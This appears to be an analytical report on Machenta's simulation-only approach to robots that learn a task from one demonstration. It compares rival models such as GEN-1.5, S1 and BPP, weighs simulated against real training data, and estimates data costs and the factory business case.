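The two-day simulation training time cited for Humanoid's KinetIQ, a possible rival to Machenta, refers to walking, not to new skills in general. Humanoid (2025) said in December 2025 that it had simulated 52.5 million seconds of walking practice in two days, and that its two-legged robot walked stably 48 hours after assembly. Euronews (2025) reported the same milestone.

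The amount of practice, about 14,600 hours, is plausible, since Humanoid's *Introducing KinetIQ* says that its whole-body controller needs roughly 15,000 hours of simulated experience. But this controller keeps the robot balanced and moves its body into the poses that another part of the software specifies; it doesn't learn to pack a box.

KinetIQ learns to handle objects from demonstrations, mostly given by a person steering the robot. Humanoid's stated goal is for trainers without engineering degrees to teach KinetIQ a reliable new behaviour within hours, from a few demonstrations. Humanoid also says that models like its own still can't do arbitrary new tasks without task-specific training. So the claim that KinetIQ learns new skills in two days through simulation is wrong if "skills" includes handling objects.

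Humanoid also uses reinforcement learning to improve manipulation, but it trains on real robots. Its *KinetIQ Ascend* explains that grippers, objects and their contacts are still hard to reproduce faithfully enough in simulation across many environments. The company also wants its robots to keep learning at customers' sites, so the difficulty of simulation isn't its only reason for training on real ones. After days of practice, the success rate rose from 80% to 98% for handing over items and from 78% to 99% for lifting a tote with both arms.

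These gains look credible because Humanoid kept running a frozen copy of the old policy for comparison. In one training run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the company noticed that the frozen copy had improved just as much, so the increase came from a change in the environment and not from training.

Simulation suits walking better than handling objects because a walking robot mostly needs an accurate model of its own body and the ground. A robot that handles objects also has to cope with whatever people put in front of it. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, likewise cites Figure's walking as a success and says simulation works less well for many other tasks. Researchers have made some progress in combining walking with handling objects. Adrien (2026), in *Ce robot a appris dans 150 000 mondes virtuels*, describes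 a humanoid that learned to walk up to an object and grasp it after practising in more than 150,000 virtual scenes.

### Vedder's case for starting with human demonstrations

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects robots to develop the way language models did. Those models first learned to imitate enormous amounts of human text, which made them fluent but also confidently wrong, because a plausible guess often scores better in imitation than admitting ignorance. Reinforcement learning then improved them by scoring whether their answers were right, and Vedder says it now takes up most of the computing used to train them.

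He thinks robot models are still in the imitation stage and have a similar reliability problem. People can correct a robot's mistakes and add the corrections to its training data, but they can't do this for every new task. He therefore proposes large-scale imitation first, then reinforcement learning in a simulator that engineers have modelled on real scenes. He specifies a traditional simulator, which calculates physics by rule instead of predicting it with a learned model.

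There is a strong case for starting with imitation when the reward comes only at the end of a task. Suppose a task has four stages, and a robot making random movements gets through each one 1 time in 100. It will complete the task once in 100 million attempts and learn almost nothing from the others. A robot that has learned by imitation to get through each stage half the time will succeed once in 16 attempts. *DreamControl* (Kalaria, Harithas et al., 2025) reports a similar result with humanoids. When a model trained on human motion guided the practice in simulation, reinforcement learning discovered solutions that it couldn't find without that guidance.

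Skild AI, an American robotics company, already works in roughly this order. Its robots learned soccer from drills based on human movements and then from more than 140 years of simulated matches against each other, as Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026) reports. Skild also uses reinforcement learning in simulation to improve its general model. It is working with NVIDIA to calculate more quickly and accurately how robots touch and grip objects, which suggests that contact is still a weak point.

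Vedder's comparison with language models has a weakness here, because a robot can exploit bad physics in a simulator, whereas a program that checks a language model's sums has no bad arithmetic to exploit. In ConCent, reinforcement learning without the fitted shapes or the contact reward completed only 6 of 20 insertions. Humanoid's results support Vedder's view that practice improves reliability, but they came from practice on real robots. However, Humanoid also found that progress in simulation and on hardware followed similar curves, which supports his case.

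Training in simulation alone can still involve imitation. If Machenta's model resembles Instant Policy, it is pretrained to imitate trajectories generated by a program. The disagreement is about whether pretraining needs real human data. MolmoBot outperformed a model trained on real recordings, which suggests that such data may not be necessary for simple tasks. ConCent needed only one demonstration to guide its reinforcement learning, partly because training could start from positions along the demonstrated path, including ones close to the hole. Real data is harder to replace for cloth, liquids and other things that simulators handle badly.

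Vedder is more persuasive about the second stage. A model that only copies successful trajectories gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which is why Instant Policy's training data needed artificial errors. Machenta could have its model practise following thousands of different simulated demonstrations, with a reward for completing each task. The result would still be one general model, so customers would not have to wait for training. But the simulator would have to model objects slipping out of the gripper, which would take much more computing than Instant Policy needed.

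## Competing models trained on real-world recordings

Between March 2026 and Machenta's funding announcement that October, at least five other groups published robot models that learn a task from one demonstration. Like Machenta's, these models take the demonstration as an input and can follow it without any change to their weights, so Machenta's main distinction is its pretraining data. The company says it uses only simulation, while most of its rivals rely heavily on recordings of real people and robots, although several add simulated data.

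### Demonstrating with a hand-held gripper

The best-documented rival is Behavior Prompting Policy (BPP), a network from Stanford and Berkeley. In *Behavior Prompting Policy* (2026), Patel, Pekarek and colleagues had people demonstrate tasks using a handheld gripper fitted with an iPhone. The phone films the task and tracks the gripper's position, so the demonstration contains pictures and movements in the same form as the robot's own data. In training, the network receives one recording of a task as its prompt and predicts the movements in other recordings of the same task, with the objects in different places.

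Most of the tests involved drawing. A finished drawing doesn't show the order of the strokes, so the robot has to follow the demonstration closely. The team trained the network in simulation on 2,000 computer-generated drawings, with five demonstrations each, and tested it on 50 new ones drawn by a person. The network's error was 33% lower than that of ICRT, an earlier in-context network, and 81% lower than that of a policy that received only a picture of the result. On a real robot arm, the network also reproduced drawings that were not in its training data, though not every time.

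BPP was trained only partly on real recordings. For the real drawing tests, people demonstrated 200 of the 1,000 training tasks and a script drove the robot through the other 800. The tests of moving objects around a table were entirely in simulation, and the unseen tasks were new combinations of familiar steps, such as opening a drawer and then putting a wine bottle on top of it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether one prompt can teach the robot an entirely new kind of movement.

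They also examined how the network uses the demonstration. As a drawing progresses, the network's attention moves along the recording, staying near the part that looks most like the current scene. When the researchers erased some of a drawing halfway through, the attention jumped back to the matching part of the recording and continued from there. This makes the network robust to disturbances, but *PACE* (2026) argues that such systems don't track how far the robot has got. If two stages of a task look alike, the network may follow the wrong one. Instant Policy had the same problem with pressing a button.

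Clumsy demonstrations did less damage than one might expect. Adding three pauses to the prompt raised the drawing error by 24%, and slowing it by a quarter raised the error by about 6%. Instant Policy sometimes stalled when the demonstrator had hesitated, but given these results, that weakness may not be inherent in learning from one example.

The startup Generalist AI works on a much larger scale. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese article on the next version, reports that the company's GEN-1 model had trained on more than 500,000 hours of data by April 2026. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published that August, describes recordings from homes, warehouses, factories and elsewhere, with no simulated data. The user demonstrates a task lasting 3 to 12 seconds, usually with a pair of hand-held grippers, and the recording goes into the model's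 context, which holds 30 seconds of input. A 12-second prompt leaves 18 seconds for the robot's recent observations, so long tasks don't fit.

Generalist tested GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, including opening jars, working zippers and taking money out of a wallet. With one demonstration and no training, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. With about 50 demonstrations of each task, which take five minutes in total, and ten small weight updates, it succeeded 83% of the time. The higher success rate is probably worth the five minutes if the robot will keep doing the task.

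Those updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model had already learned most of what it needed during pretraining. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. Li reports that Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, considers GEN-1.5 the best result so far in learning a new task from one demonstration, a goal he calls the field's holy grail.

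GEN-1.5 could also follow some demonstrations recorded in a simulator. Machenta's problem is almost the reverse, since its model has trained in simulation and has to follow a real demonstration. Generalist's result is only weak evidence that Machenta's approach will work, because GEN-1.5 had learned to grasp and push from real recordings and took only the outline of the task from simulation. Machenta's model has to learn to grasp and push in simulation too.

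### Showing the robot a video

The other three models can learn from a video of a person doing the task. This is more convenient for the user, but a video contains no gripper movements, so the model has to infer what the robot's gripper should do.

Rhoda AI, an American startup, uses two networks. One predicts the next moments as video, and the other calculates which robot movements would produce what the video shows. The first can learn from ordinary footage with no robot in it. The Robot Report says Rhoda pretrains on hundreds of millions of videos and then trains on a smaller amount of robot data. Rhoda AI's *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* (March 2026) lists imitating a person after one demonstration among the model's abilities, but its overview gives no success rate for this.

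The same overview says the model can reliably do long, complex tasks with about 10 hours of robot data. RoboPapers' *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners*, a podcast episode with Rhoda's team, puts the minimum for a new task at 20 hours. Both figures are small for robotics, but they describe additional training, not one-shot learning.

LingBot-VA 2.0, from the robotics team of the Chinese company Ant Group, also predicts video and movements together. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its training data, which includes internet images and video, and thousands of hours each of robot recordings and first-person video of people handling objects. To learn from demonstrations, the model also needs paired videos of a person and a robot doing the same task. The team used AI video generators to turn robot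 recordings into videos of people, and collected more than 50,000 pairs covering over 5,000 tasks.

The published demonstration of in-context learning is modest. Zhang and colleagues trained the model further on four tasks in one scene, such as putting a paper cup on a white plate, using 15 demonstrations of each. They then showed it videos of four new combinations, such as putting the same cup on a silver plate. The robot carried them out without another change to its weights, but the team gives no success rate. Since the model had already been trained on most of these objects and plates, the videos mainly had to show which object should go where.

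Skild AI makes a stronger claim for S1, its model from August. According to *Introducing S1*, the robot can watch one video and then do an unfamiliar task lasting up to ten minutes, such as potting a plant or cooking a pancake. In one trial, a person started recording at 9:16 pm and finished by 9:22, and the robot began potting about five minutes later, at 9:27.

S1 also worked when Skild moved the objects from their positions in the video or replaced them with others that serve the same purpose. Its performance dropped considerably when a new layout forced the robot to do half the actions with its other arm, because the video no longer showed a plan the robot could use.

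### Why the success rates can't be ranked

The table covers learning from one demonstration. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Training data | What the user shows | Change to weights | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPP | Human and scripted demonstrations, partly simulated | Task done with a hand-held gripper, or a simulated demonstration | None | Unseen drawings, simulated and real; 20 unseen table tasks, simulated | Drawing error 33% below ICRT's in simulation; success rate — |
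| Rhoda's model | Hundreds of millions of videos, then robot data | A person doing the task | None | — | — |
| LingBot-VA 2.0 | Internet video, human and robot recordings, some synthetic data | Video of a person | None after the video, but earlier training on 60 demonstrations in the same scene | Four new combinations of objects and plates | — |
| GEN-1.5 | Real recordings only | 3 to 12 seconds, usually with hand-held grippers | None | Ten short tasks | 59% |
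| S1 | Robot recordings, hand-held grippers, human video and simulation | Video of a person | None | Skild's own set of unseen tasks | 66% of steps, with human help after failures |

S1's 66% isn't directly comparable to GEN-1.5's 59%, because Skild scored each step separately. Whenever the robot failed, a person intervened so that it could attempt the next step. If every step had a 66% chance of success and nobody helped, a robot would finish a ten-step task only 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 1.6% of the time. S1's filmed tasks have dozens of steps, so either they were much easier for it than the average benchmark task, or Skild chose unusually good attempts to show. GEN-1.5's tasks are so short that some might count as a single step in Skild's test.

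It is also hard to know how new a task is to a model. Skild says its unseen tasks never appeared in pretraining. Generalist says it didn't prepare its data with the test tasks in mind, but it also chose those tasks without regard to what the data contained, so the model may have seen people open thousands of jars. Skild argues that rival results mostly involve short or familiar tasks. Skild has an interest in saying so, but Generalist's description doesn't rule out that its test tasks were familiar.

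The demonstrations also differ in how much information they give the robot. A hand-held gripper records exactly where to grasp and when to close, which a video of a hand doesn't. Instant Policy succeeded in 89% of its real attempts, more than either of the big models, but it normally had two demonstrations and handled the same objects the person had. Its higher success rate is therefore weak evidence that Instant Policy, a network trained on one gaming card, is the most capable of the three.

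Nobody outside these groups seems to have tested the models on the same tasks. Testing is slow even inside a company. In December, Paxton (2026) quoted Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna, who called evaluation "the bottleneck" because getting a good signal takes a long time once models work fairly well.

### How the ability grows with data

Skild's most useful experiment compares two versions of its own model, one prompted with a video and the other with a written instruction. Skild trained both on the same data with the same amount of computing, kept the networks otherwise identical, and varied the amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 hours.

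With 1,000 hours of training data, the video version completed 43% of steps in familiar tasks, against 53% for the version with written instructions. Skild's explanation is that a network with little data can rely on irrelevant details, and a video contains more of them than a short sentence. As the data grew, the video version overtook the other on familiar tasks. At 100,000 hours, it completed 66% of steps in unseen tasks, against 9% for the version with written instructions.

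The 9% result may understate how well written instructions work, because Skild doesn't say how detailed its instructions were. The company also measured how much ordinary training it would take to match one video. The language version needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to reach 66%, and 2,000 to reach 86%. Collecting demonstrations may still be worthwhile for a robot that will do one job for years.

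Skild's larger datasets probably also contained more tasks. If so, its experiment can't separate the effect of more hours from the effect of more tasks. Patel and colleagues separated these effects for drawing tasks. With a fixed total number of demonstrations, their network learned new drawings better from many tasks with a few demonstrations each than from a few tasks with many demonstrations each. Its error kept falling until there were about 1,000 training tasks.

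In a test with sweaters, BPP was trained on only three ways of folding. It sometimes made the wrong fold, though it folded competently. A network given written instructions did all three folds reliably. With so few tasks in training, BPP had apparently not learned to use the demonstration to decide which task to do.

These results favour Machenta in one respect, since a program can generate new tasks faster than people can record them. But the tasks must also differ in useful ways. Instant Policy's performance on recognisable tasks levelled off even though its program never ran out of new tasks. Vedder calls the internet a "Novelty Pump" for language models because nearly every new page contained something new to the model. A simulator that follows a few fixed rules may produce very little novelty per example, however many it generates.

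### Does a model have to be trained for it?

Language models developed in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in their input, without being specifically trained for it. The roboticist Paxton (2026) writes in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* that this ability doesn't seem to arise naturally in robot models, so developers often have to train them deliberately to follow an earlier video. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *RICL* that robot models pretrained by ordinary imitation don't naturally acquire in-context learning, but that further training on a small set of demonstrations can add it.

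S1, LingBot-VA 2.0, BPP and Instant Policy all fit Paxton's view, because their developers gave them a demonstration as input during training. GEN-1.5 is the exception, as Generalist says it neither trained the model for in-context learning nor changed the network to encourage it. The company trained the model on continuous stretches of people's activity and found afterwards that it could follow a demonstration placed in its context.

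One of Generalist's suggested explanations would partly reconcile the two views. Physical work is repetitive. When somebody packs boxes in a warehouse, how they handle the first box often helps to predict how they will handle the second. A model trained on enough recordings of such work might learn to look back for an example without anyone planning it. Instant Policy's program creates this repetition deliberately by putting several trajectories of one pseudo-task in a row. If the explanation is right, the repetition matters more than whether it was deliberate. Generalist offers it only as a hypothesis, and its model may have needed vastly more data because the useful repetitions were accidental.

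Developers may also be able to avoid training a robot model. 机器之心's *看一遍就会，三星&上交提出RoboICL新方法* (2026) describes RoboICL, a method from Samsung and Shanghai Jiao Tong University that uses OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra without changing its weights. The system gives the model a few demonstrations and a running record of what the robot has done and how the scene has changed. If that approach works broadly, Machenta and its rivals will both face competition from models that weren't built for robots.

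Paxton praises Instant Policy as an early proof of the idea but calls it "a bit limited" in the types of task it could perform, which he describes as pick-and-place. That slightly undersells it, since the robot also turned taps and folded things, but his main point is fair. Instant Policy's tasks were short, used one gripper and mostly involved moving rigid objects, while S1 and GEN-1.5 handle two-armed tasks with much more complicated contact. Paxton was judging the 2024 research, not Machenta's current model, and he wrote two months before the company announced its funding.

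### The case for each kind of data

Real-world recordings capture real physics, such as how a jar lid sticks and how a person's hand shifts its grip to open it, so nobody has to program these details. The lighting, clutter and worn surfaces are also real, which leaves a model trained on enough recordings with less of a sim-to-real gap to cross. Unlike Instant Policy's random waypoints, the recordings contain human habits, such as picking up a knife by the handle or steadying a bowl while stirring.

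However, a video doesn't measure the force of contact, such as how hard a hand squeezes a sponge. Human videos also don't contain robot movements, so developers have to estimate them. For LingBot-VA 2.0, Zhang and colleagues treated the thumb as one jaw of a gripper and the four fingers as the other, and calculated the distance between them. Using all the fingers keeps this estimate stable when the tracking software misplaces one, but an error in the position of the whole hand ends up in the training data.

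A simulator doesn't have this problem, because the program already stores the position of every object. It can also create matching trajectories automatically, while Zhang and colleagues had to generate videos of people to get their 50,000 matching pairs. Simulations are easy to vary as well.

Skild, which uses several kinds of data, rates simulation highly for how easily it scales but low for diversity. A program can produce endless scenes, but somebody has to build the objects and write the rules, and the scenes will leave out whatever that person didn't think of. By contrast, people filmed in their own kitchens often do unexpected things.

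Simulated data can contain human habits too. For *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026), people wearing virtual-reality headsets controlled a pair of simulated robot hands. They used different strategies for open-ended tasks such as building a tower of blocks. This method keeps the exact labels of simulation but loses some of its speed, since each hour of data again takes an hour of somebody's time.

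Most of the rivals already train on both real-world and simulated data. LingBot-VA 2.0's training data includes a large simulated dataset called InternData-A1. Skild lists simulation among its sources without giving its share, and NVIDIA says its collaboration with Skild includes generating synthetic data. GEN-1.5 is the only one of the five clearly stated to have used no simulation in pretraining. GEN-1.5 and Machenta's model come closest to using only one kind of data, but their success rates can't be compared because Machenta has published none.

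### The experiment that would decide it

A fair comparison would require training the same network twice with the same amount of computing, once on simulated data and once on real recordings. Both versions would then receive the same demonstrations of new tasks, and each would control a real robot through many attempts at each task, with no change to the weights. The tasks should include both simple placing and work with things that simulators handle badly, such as cloth, because each kind of data might give better results on some tasks.

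Researchers would also have to decide whether to match the two versions by hours of data or by spending. Training each on 10,000 hours would show which kind of data improves the model more per hour. Spending the same amount on each would be more useful to a company, and would allow far more hours of simulated data. A third version trained on a mixture would show whether Machenta gains or loses by excluding real data.

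No one appears to have published this experiment for learning from one demonstration. The closest is *InternData-A1* (2025), which pretrained the π0 robot model on simulated data and compared it with π0 pretrained on its original real recordings. The simulation-trained model did better on 49 simulated tasks and about equally well on nine real ones, which used three types of robot and included folding clothes. *InternData-A1* suggests that imperfect physics does less harm than one would think because many tasks tolerate small errors and approximate contact.

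That is good evidence that simulated pretraining can compete, but the original recordings are closed to outsiders, so the InternData-A1 team could not match the two datasets in size or content. Both versions also had further training on each test task, which could hide a weakness in the pretraining. A robot that learns in context doesn't get this further training. MolmoBot's win over π0.5 has a different limitation, since those robots followed written instructions.

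Two other studies suggest that combining real and simulated data may work best. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) started with π0.5, a later model pretrained largely on real recordings, and had a robot arm move a chess king between squares. With 128 real demonstrations, the model succeeded in 2 of 25 attempts. When it was first trained on the task in simulation, it succeeded in 18. The difference is far too large to be luck, but it shows the value of simulating one known task, not of general pretraining in simulation.

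*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) found that training on simulated and real data together worked better on three benchmark tasks than pretraining in simulation and then training on real data. The success rate rose from 77% to 92.5% for fitting a nut, from 21.5% to 49.5% for putting a mug away, and from 22.5% to 26% for hanging one up. If this holds for in-context learning, Machenta's policy of using no real data in training will somewhat reduce performance, and adding a few real recordings at the end may not fully make up the loss.

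## The cost of data and the factory business case

Machenta hopes to avoid the cost of real recordings by generating its data. The saving is hard to estimate because robotics companies often announce what they have raised or plan to spend but rarely disclose what they have spent.

### What rivals pay for recordings

Figure, the American humanoid maker, has committed the largest sum. Its Index app pays people to film themselves doing housework or their jobs. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company will spend over $1 billion in 12 months on data and computing together, with no split given. Koetsier (2026), in *Here’s A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don’t Need A Billion Dollars*, therefore overstates Index by describing it as a billion-dollar commitment to collecting real-world data. When Figure announced this commitment, it had paid contributors $15 million over about four months.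 They had uploaded 16 million videos, so the average payment was about 94 cents per video.

People upload 30 minutes of video to the app every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that rate, Figure would need about 56 years to collect the 100,000 years of data that Ken Goldberg thinks robots lack. The company says it is on a path to collecting 100 times more, which would cut that time to about seven months. But if payments rose in proportion, contributors would receive $375 million a month, and the whole billion would last less than three months. Figure must expect either to pay much less for data or to grow more slowly than "100x" suggests.

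Figure has also committed $3.5 billion to computing from the data-centre company Nscale. The first chips should arrive in the second half of 2027, according to The Rundown's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI*. Together, the two commitments total more than twice the $1.9 billion that Koetsier says Figure has raised. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI plans $3.5 billion humanoid supercomputer build* calls the financing unresolved.

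Several startups collect footage for other companies on much smaller budgets. The Next Web reports that the Munich company microagi pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working. According to Semafor's *Robot-data startup raises largest seed round ever in Germany* (2026), microagi has also cleaned New York apartments for free in exchange for permission to record everything.

Maxinsights, in California, has more than 5,000 contractors in six countries. It told Dina (*Maxinsights*, 2026) that it had captured over 2 million hours of footage, with 1.5 million ready for training. It says it supplied all 200,000 hours of first-person data used for one model from the robotics company Genesis AI.

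| Company | Raised | Committed | Known spending on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | About $1.9 billion | Over $1 billion for data and computing, plus $3.5 billion for computing | $15 million to contributors |
| Microagi | $55 million in its seed round | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Maxinsights | $30 million in its seed round | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Machenta | $40 million in its seed round | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

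*In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that a fourth data company, Memories.ai, has raised $16 million in total and says people recorded more than 1 million hours in the first month of its platform's trial. Unless customers' payments covered some of the cost, the footage can't have cost more than $16 an hour. At that price, 200,000 hours would cost $3.2 million, which Machenta could afford. Data companies presumably charge their customers more than this, but companies other than Figure can evidently afford raw video.

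Turning video into training data costs extra. Rick Zhuang, who works on Nvidia's models of the physical world, told Shao that people still have to review the labels when objects hide part of a hand or one action blends into the next. Figure has built a five-stage process to remove bad, fraudulent and repetitive videos and describe the rest. Machenta can skip most of this work because its program already has the exact position of every virtual object. Simulation also avoids filming bystanders without their consent and managing thousands of contractors, which would be hard for Machenta's 11 people.

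### What simulation costs

Simulated data also costs money, though the computing can be very cheap. Instant Policy's main training run took five days on one gaming graphics card, which would cost $60 at a rental price of 50 cents an hour. The two researchers' time must have cost far more.

A commercial model would need a different budget. Suppose Machenta rents 1,000 data-centre chips for a year at $2 an hour each. The bill is

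1,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $17.5 million,

or 44% of its seed round. Some of those chips would train the network, which a company using real recordings also has to pay for. The rest would generate data, and realistic images or physics would increase their number.

Engineers also have to build the simulator. They need 3D models of many objects and rules for varying them, and must find out where the results differ from reality. Ten engineers at an assumed $200,000 a year would cost $2 million a year. Unlike payments to contractors, this cost doesn't rise with every extra hour of data, so simulation becomes cheaper relative to contractors as the dataset grows. That advantage is smaller if the extra data contains little that is new, as happened with Instant Policy.

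Antioch sells simulation but doesn't promise to replace real data completely. Co-founder Harry Mellsop told Koetsier that real data remains the gold standard, and he objects to Figure's approach mainly because most companies can't afford it. Even if Machenta trains on no real data, it still needs real robots and people to test the model on them.

If Figure's commitments are a guide, computing may cost a large robotics company more than recordings do. Machenta can avoid paying for recordings, but it will have to compete with such companies for the same chips.

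### Who needs a robot that learns quickly

In high-mix, low-volume production, a factory might assemble 300 circuit boards for one customer and then 500 of a different design for the next. It can't spread the cost of programming a robot over years of identical work, as a car plant can.

The market is large, although the available estimates come from people selling to it. Tomaz Stolfa, chief executive of the Slovenian startup Sunrise Robotics, told Fortune (2025) that 60% of European manufacturers work this way. *Why we invested in Sunrise Robotics*, by Plural, one of the company's investors, puts such work at 65% of Europe's production base. The first figure appears to be a share of manufacturers and the second a share of production, which can differ because a small workshop and a car maker each count as one manufacturer but produce very different amounts.

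Factories can sometimes change products without teaching their robots anything new. In a case study by the robot maker FANUC, a conventional robot cell assembles three versions of a product, and its operator says switching the program takes a few minutes. The cell's part carriers also have a quick-change system. Machenta could offer little improvement there. Its potential customers are factories that often get products their robots have never handled.

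Factories have other options too. According to NVIDIA, the company Workr uses pretrained vision models to locate unfamiliar industrial parts, which speeds up development when parts change often. If the robot's movements stay roughly the same and only the part differs, finding the part may be most of the problem.

### What one demonstration saves

Suppose a factory would otherwise use behavioural cloning with 200 demonstrations per task. At 61 seconds each, the rate in Imperial's thousand-task experiment, recording them takes about 3.4 hours. Assume that training the network takes another 8 hours. With one demonstration and no training, the factory saves

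199 × 61 seconds + 8 hours ≈ 11.4 hours

for each new task. Over a year with *n* new tasks, it saves 11.4*n* hours.

| New tasks per year | Total time saved | Part of it that a person would have spent demonstrating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 hours | 7 hours |
| 12 | 136 hours | 40 hours |
| 50 | 569 hours | 169 hours |
| 250 | 2,843 hours | 843 hours |

The difference would matter little to a factory with two new tasks a year. A factory with a new task every working day couldn't use behavioural cloning on these assumptions, because preparing for each task would take longer than an eight-hour shift.

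The table includes only tasks that are new to the robot. If an old product returns, the factory can load the network it trained last time, just as Machenta's customer could reuse a stored demonstration. The total also overstates lost production, because the robot can keep doing its old job while a computer trains the new network overnight.

The comparison with 200 demonstrations may soon be out of date as well. Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 reached its higher success rate after only five minutes of demonstrations and a brief update to its weights. Compared with a rival like that, Machenta would save a customer minutes per task, which would matter only if it were as reliable as the rival.

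### A thousand parts a day

A robot that handles 1,000 parts a day fails 10 times a day at a 99% success rate and once a day at 99.9%. The table uses an assumed two minutes of operator time for each failure.

| Success rate | Failures per day | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 90% | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 99% | 10 | 20 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2 minutes |

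A robot that succeeds 80% of the time, roughly what many of the better research systems achieve, needs somebody beside it for most of a shift, so the factory might as well have that person do the job.

Suppose a robot taught with one demonstration is 99% reliable, while one trained on 200 is 99.9% reliable. Nobody has published such a comparison, but the example shows how teaching time and reliability trade off. The first robot saves about 202 minutes of demonstrating but takes up 18 more minutes of the operator's time every day, so the saving is gone after 11 days. A workshop that changes tasks every week should use the single demonstration, and a factory that will make the same part for three months should record the other 199.

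If the quickly taught robot is only 90% reliable, it takes an extra 198 minutes a day, which cancels the time saved by fast teaching in about one day. Fast teaching is therefore most valuable for short production runs, and even then the robot has to be fairly reliable.

Checking a robot's reliability can take longer than teaching it. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, engineers need about 3,000 consecutive successes, or three days of production. For 99%, they need about 300. A workshop making a batch of 500 parts would finish the job before it could establish the 99.9% rate. The workshop would have to rely on the model's record across many other tasks, so a supplier of instantly taught robots needs to publish that record.

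Good recovery from errors can make up for a mediocre success rate. If a robot succeeds 99% of the time and tries again after each failure, and the second attempt is just as likely to work, both attempts fail only

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of the time. That is one unresolved failure every ten days instead of ten a day. But second attempts often fail for the same reason as the first. A robot that has mistaken a shadow for the edge of a box will probably do so again, and one that has snapped a circuit board can't retry at all. A robot taught with one clean demonstration would also depend on its pretraining for the ability to recover.

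### Speed, safety and fixtures

Small differences in speed add up over a production run. In a case study by the robot maker ABB, new motion settings raised a Sunrise cell's output from 72 to 90 parts an hour, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Factory robots trained in virtual worlds win $40m backing* (2026). That cuts the time per part from 50 seconds to 40, which saves 2.8 hours a day at 1,000 parts a day. After about four days, the faster settings have saved as much time as teaching the robot with one demonstration instead of 200. A robot that copies the pace of a slow, careful demonstration could lose all the time its owner saved on teaching.

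Safety also limits speed. Sunrise's cells have radar that slows or stops the arms when a worker comes too close. A factory also has to assess the risks of a robot installation, and may have to reassess them when a new task involves a sharp part or a different tool. The demonstration doesn't establish that the movements it teaches the robot are safe with somebody nearby.

A new product may also need new fixtures, which hold parts in place, or grippers shaped for particular objects, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. It points out that the economics of changing tasks depend on how much of this preparation each change requires. If a workshop has to wait a week for a new fixture, cutting the lesson from a day to a minute shortens the changeover only slightly. A closed-loop model might reduce the need for fixtures by finding parts that lie in slightly different positions. That could be worth more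 to a factory than the faster lesson, but Machenta would have to show that its model is precise enough.

### Robots already on factory floors

Sunrise provides the best commercial evidence that simulation-trained robots can do useful factory work. It announced $40 million in equity and debt on 1 December 2026, the same amount as Machenta's round. The company says its cells have run in customers' production for 18 months and that each handles more than 1,000 parts a day (Stanislavova, 2026, *Sunrise Robotics Raises €34.5M Series A Led by Atomico*). The cells mostly work in electronics plants, where they load circuit boards for testing and separate individual boards from larger panels. Some customers are expanding from one cell to several, which is better evidence than the throughput because it suggests that the first cell was worth having.

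Each cell has two arms, and the basic hardware is the same for every customer. Sunrise films the customer's workstation and a person doing the task, builds a virtual replica and trains the robot in it before delivery. When a cell makes a mistake in the factory, the company turns it into a test for later versions of its software. Sunrise says a cell can run unattended for up to a full shift, and that it retries or moves to a safe position before calling an operator.

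This supports simulation more than it supports Machenta's particular method, because Sunrise trains each robot for a known workstation. Sunrise's approach also takes longer than its advertising suggests. Plural says customers can deploy the cells in hours instead of months. A cell at Asteelflash, an electronics manufacturer in Bedford, did start working within hours of its arrival, but Sunrise had first collected data there a few months earlier, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. The "hours" figure excludes that preparation, much as Machenta's "instantly" excludes pretraining. But Sunrise has to repeat its preparation for every new customer, so Machenta could have an advantage if its model were reliable enough.

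Reimagine Robotics, based in London and Sydney, is closer to Machenta in what it offers users. A worker shows the robot a task, watches it try and corrects its mistakes. The company says that, in a project to take apart used hard drives, it cut the time needed to prototype and test a new behaviour from about a day to about 10 minutes, according to The Robot Report's *Reimagine Robotics emerges from stealth with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026). A prototype may still need a lot of work before it can run all day in production, but faster testing lets engineers discard bad ideas sooner.

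At a made-to-order plastics business, Reimagine's robots look after 3D printers overnight, removing the print beds, operating latches and pressing controls. This work suits a quickly taught robot because a print can take hours, so it matters little whether the robot removes it in 20 seconds or 60. The customer's own staff then taught the robots to help with washing, curing and drying, which is evidence that factory staff will teach robots themselves if the process is easy enough.

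These deployments are still unusual. The investment firm Redalpine writes in *Why we invested in microagi* that people who visit factories almost never find the kind of robots they have seen in demonstrations. Microagi had five companies collecting data in July 2026 and only one preparing to deploy robots, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microagi nabs $55M to teach factory robots how to work* (2026). Microagi places its own engineers at each customer's site, an expense that a robot anyone can teach is supposed to remove.

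### What Machenta could charge for

Machenta does not appear to have named a customer, a release date or a price. It also has not made clear whether it will sell software to robot makers, license it to factories or supply complete robots. Sunrise sells a standard workstation, while microagi buys robots, often from the Chinese makers Unitree and UBTech, and leases them to factories. If Machenta sells only software, its customers will still have to pay for an arm, a gripper and cameras. Cenotian raised its $48 million to finance such projects, which suggests upfront cost stops some factories from automating even when the robot is good enough.

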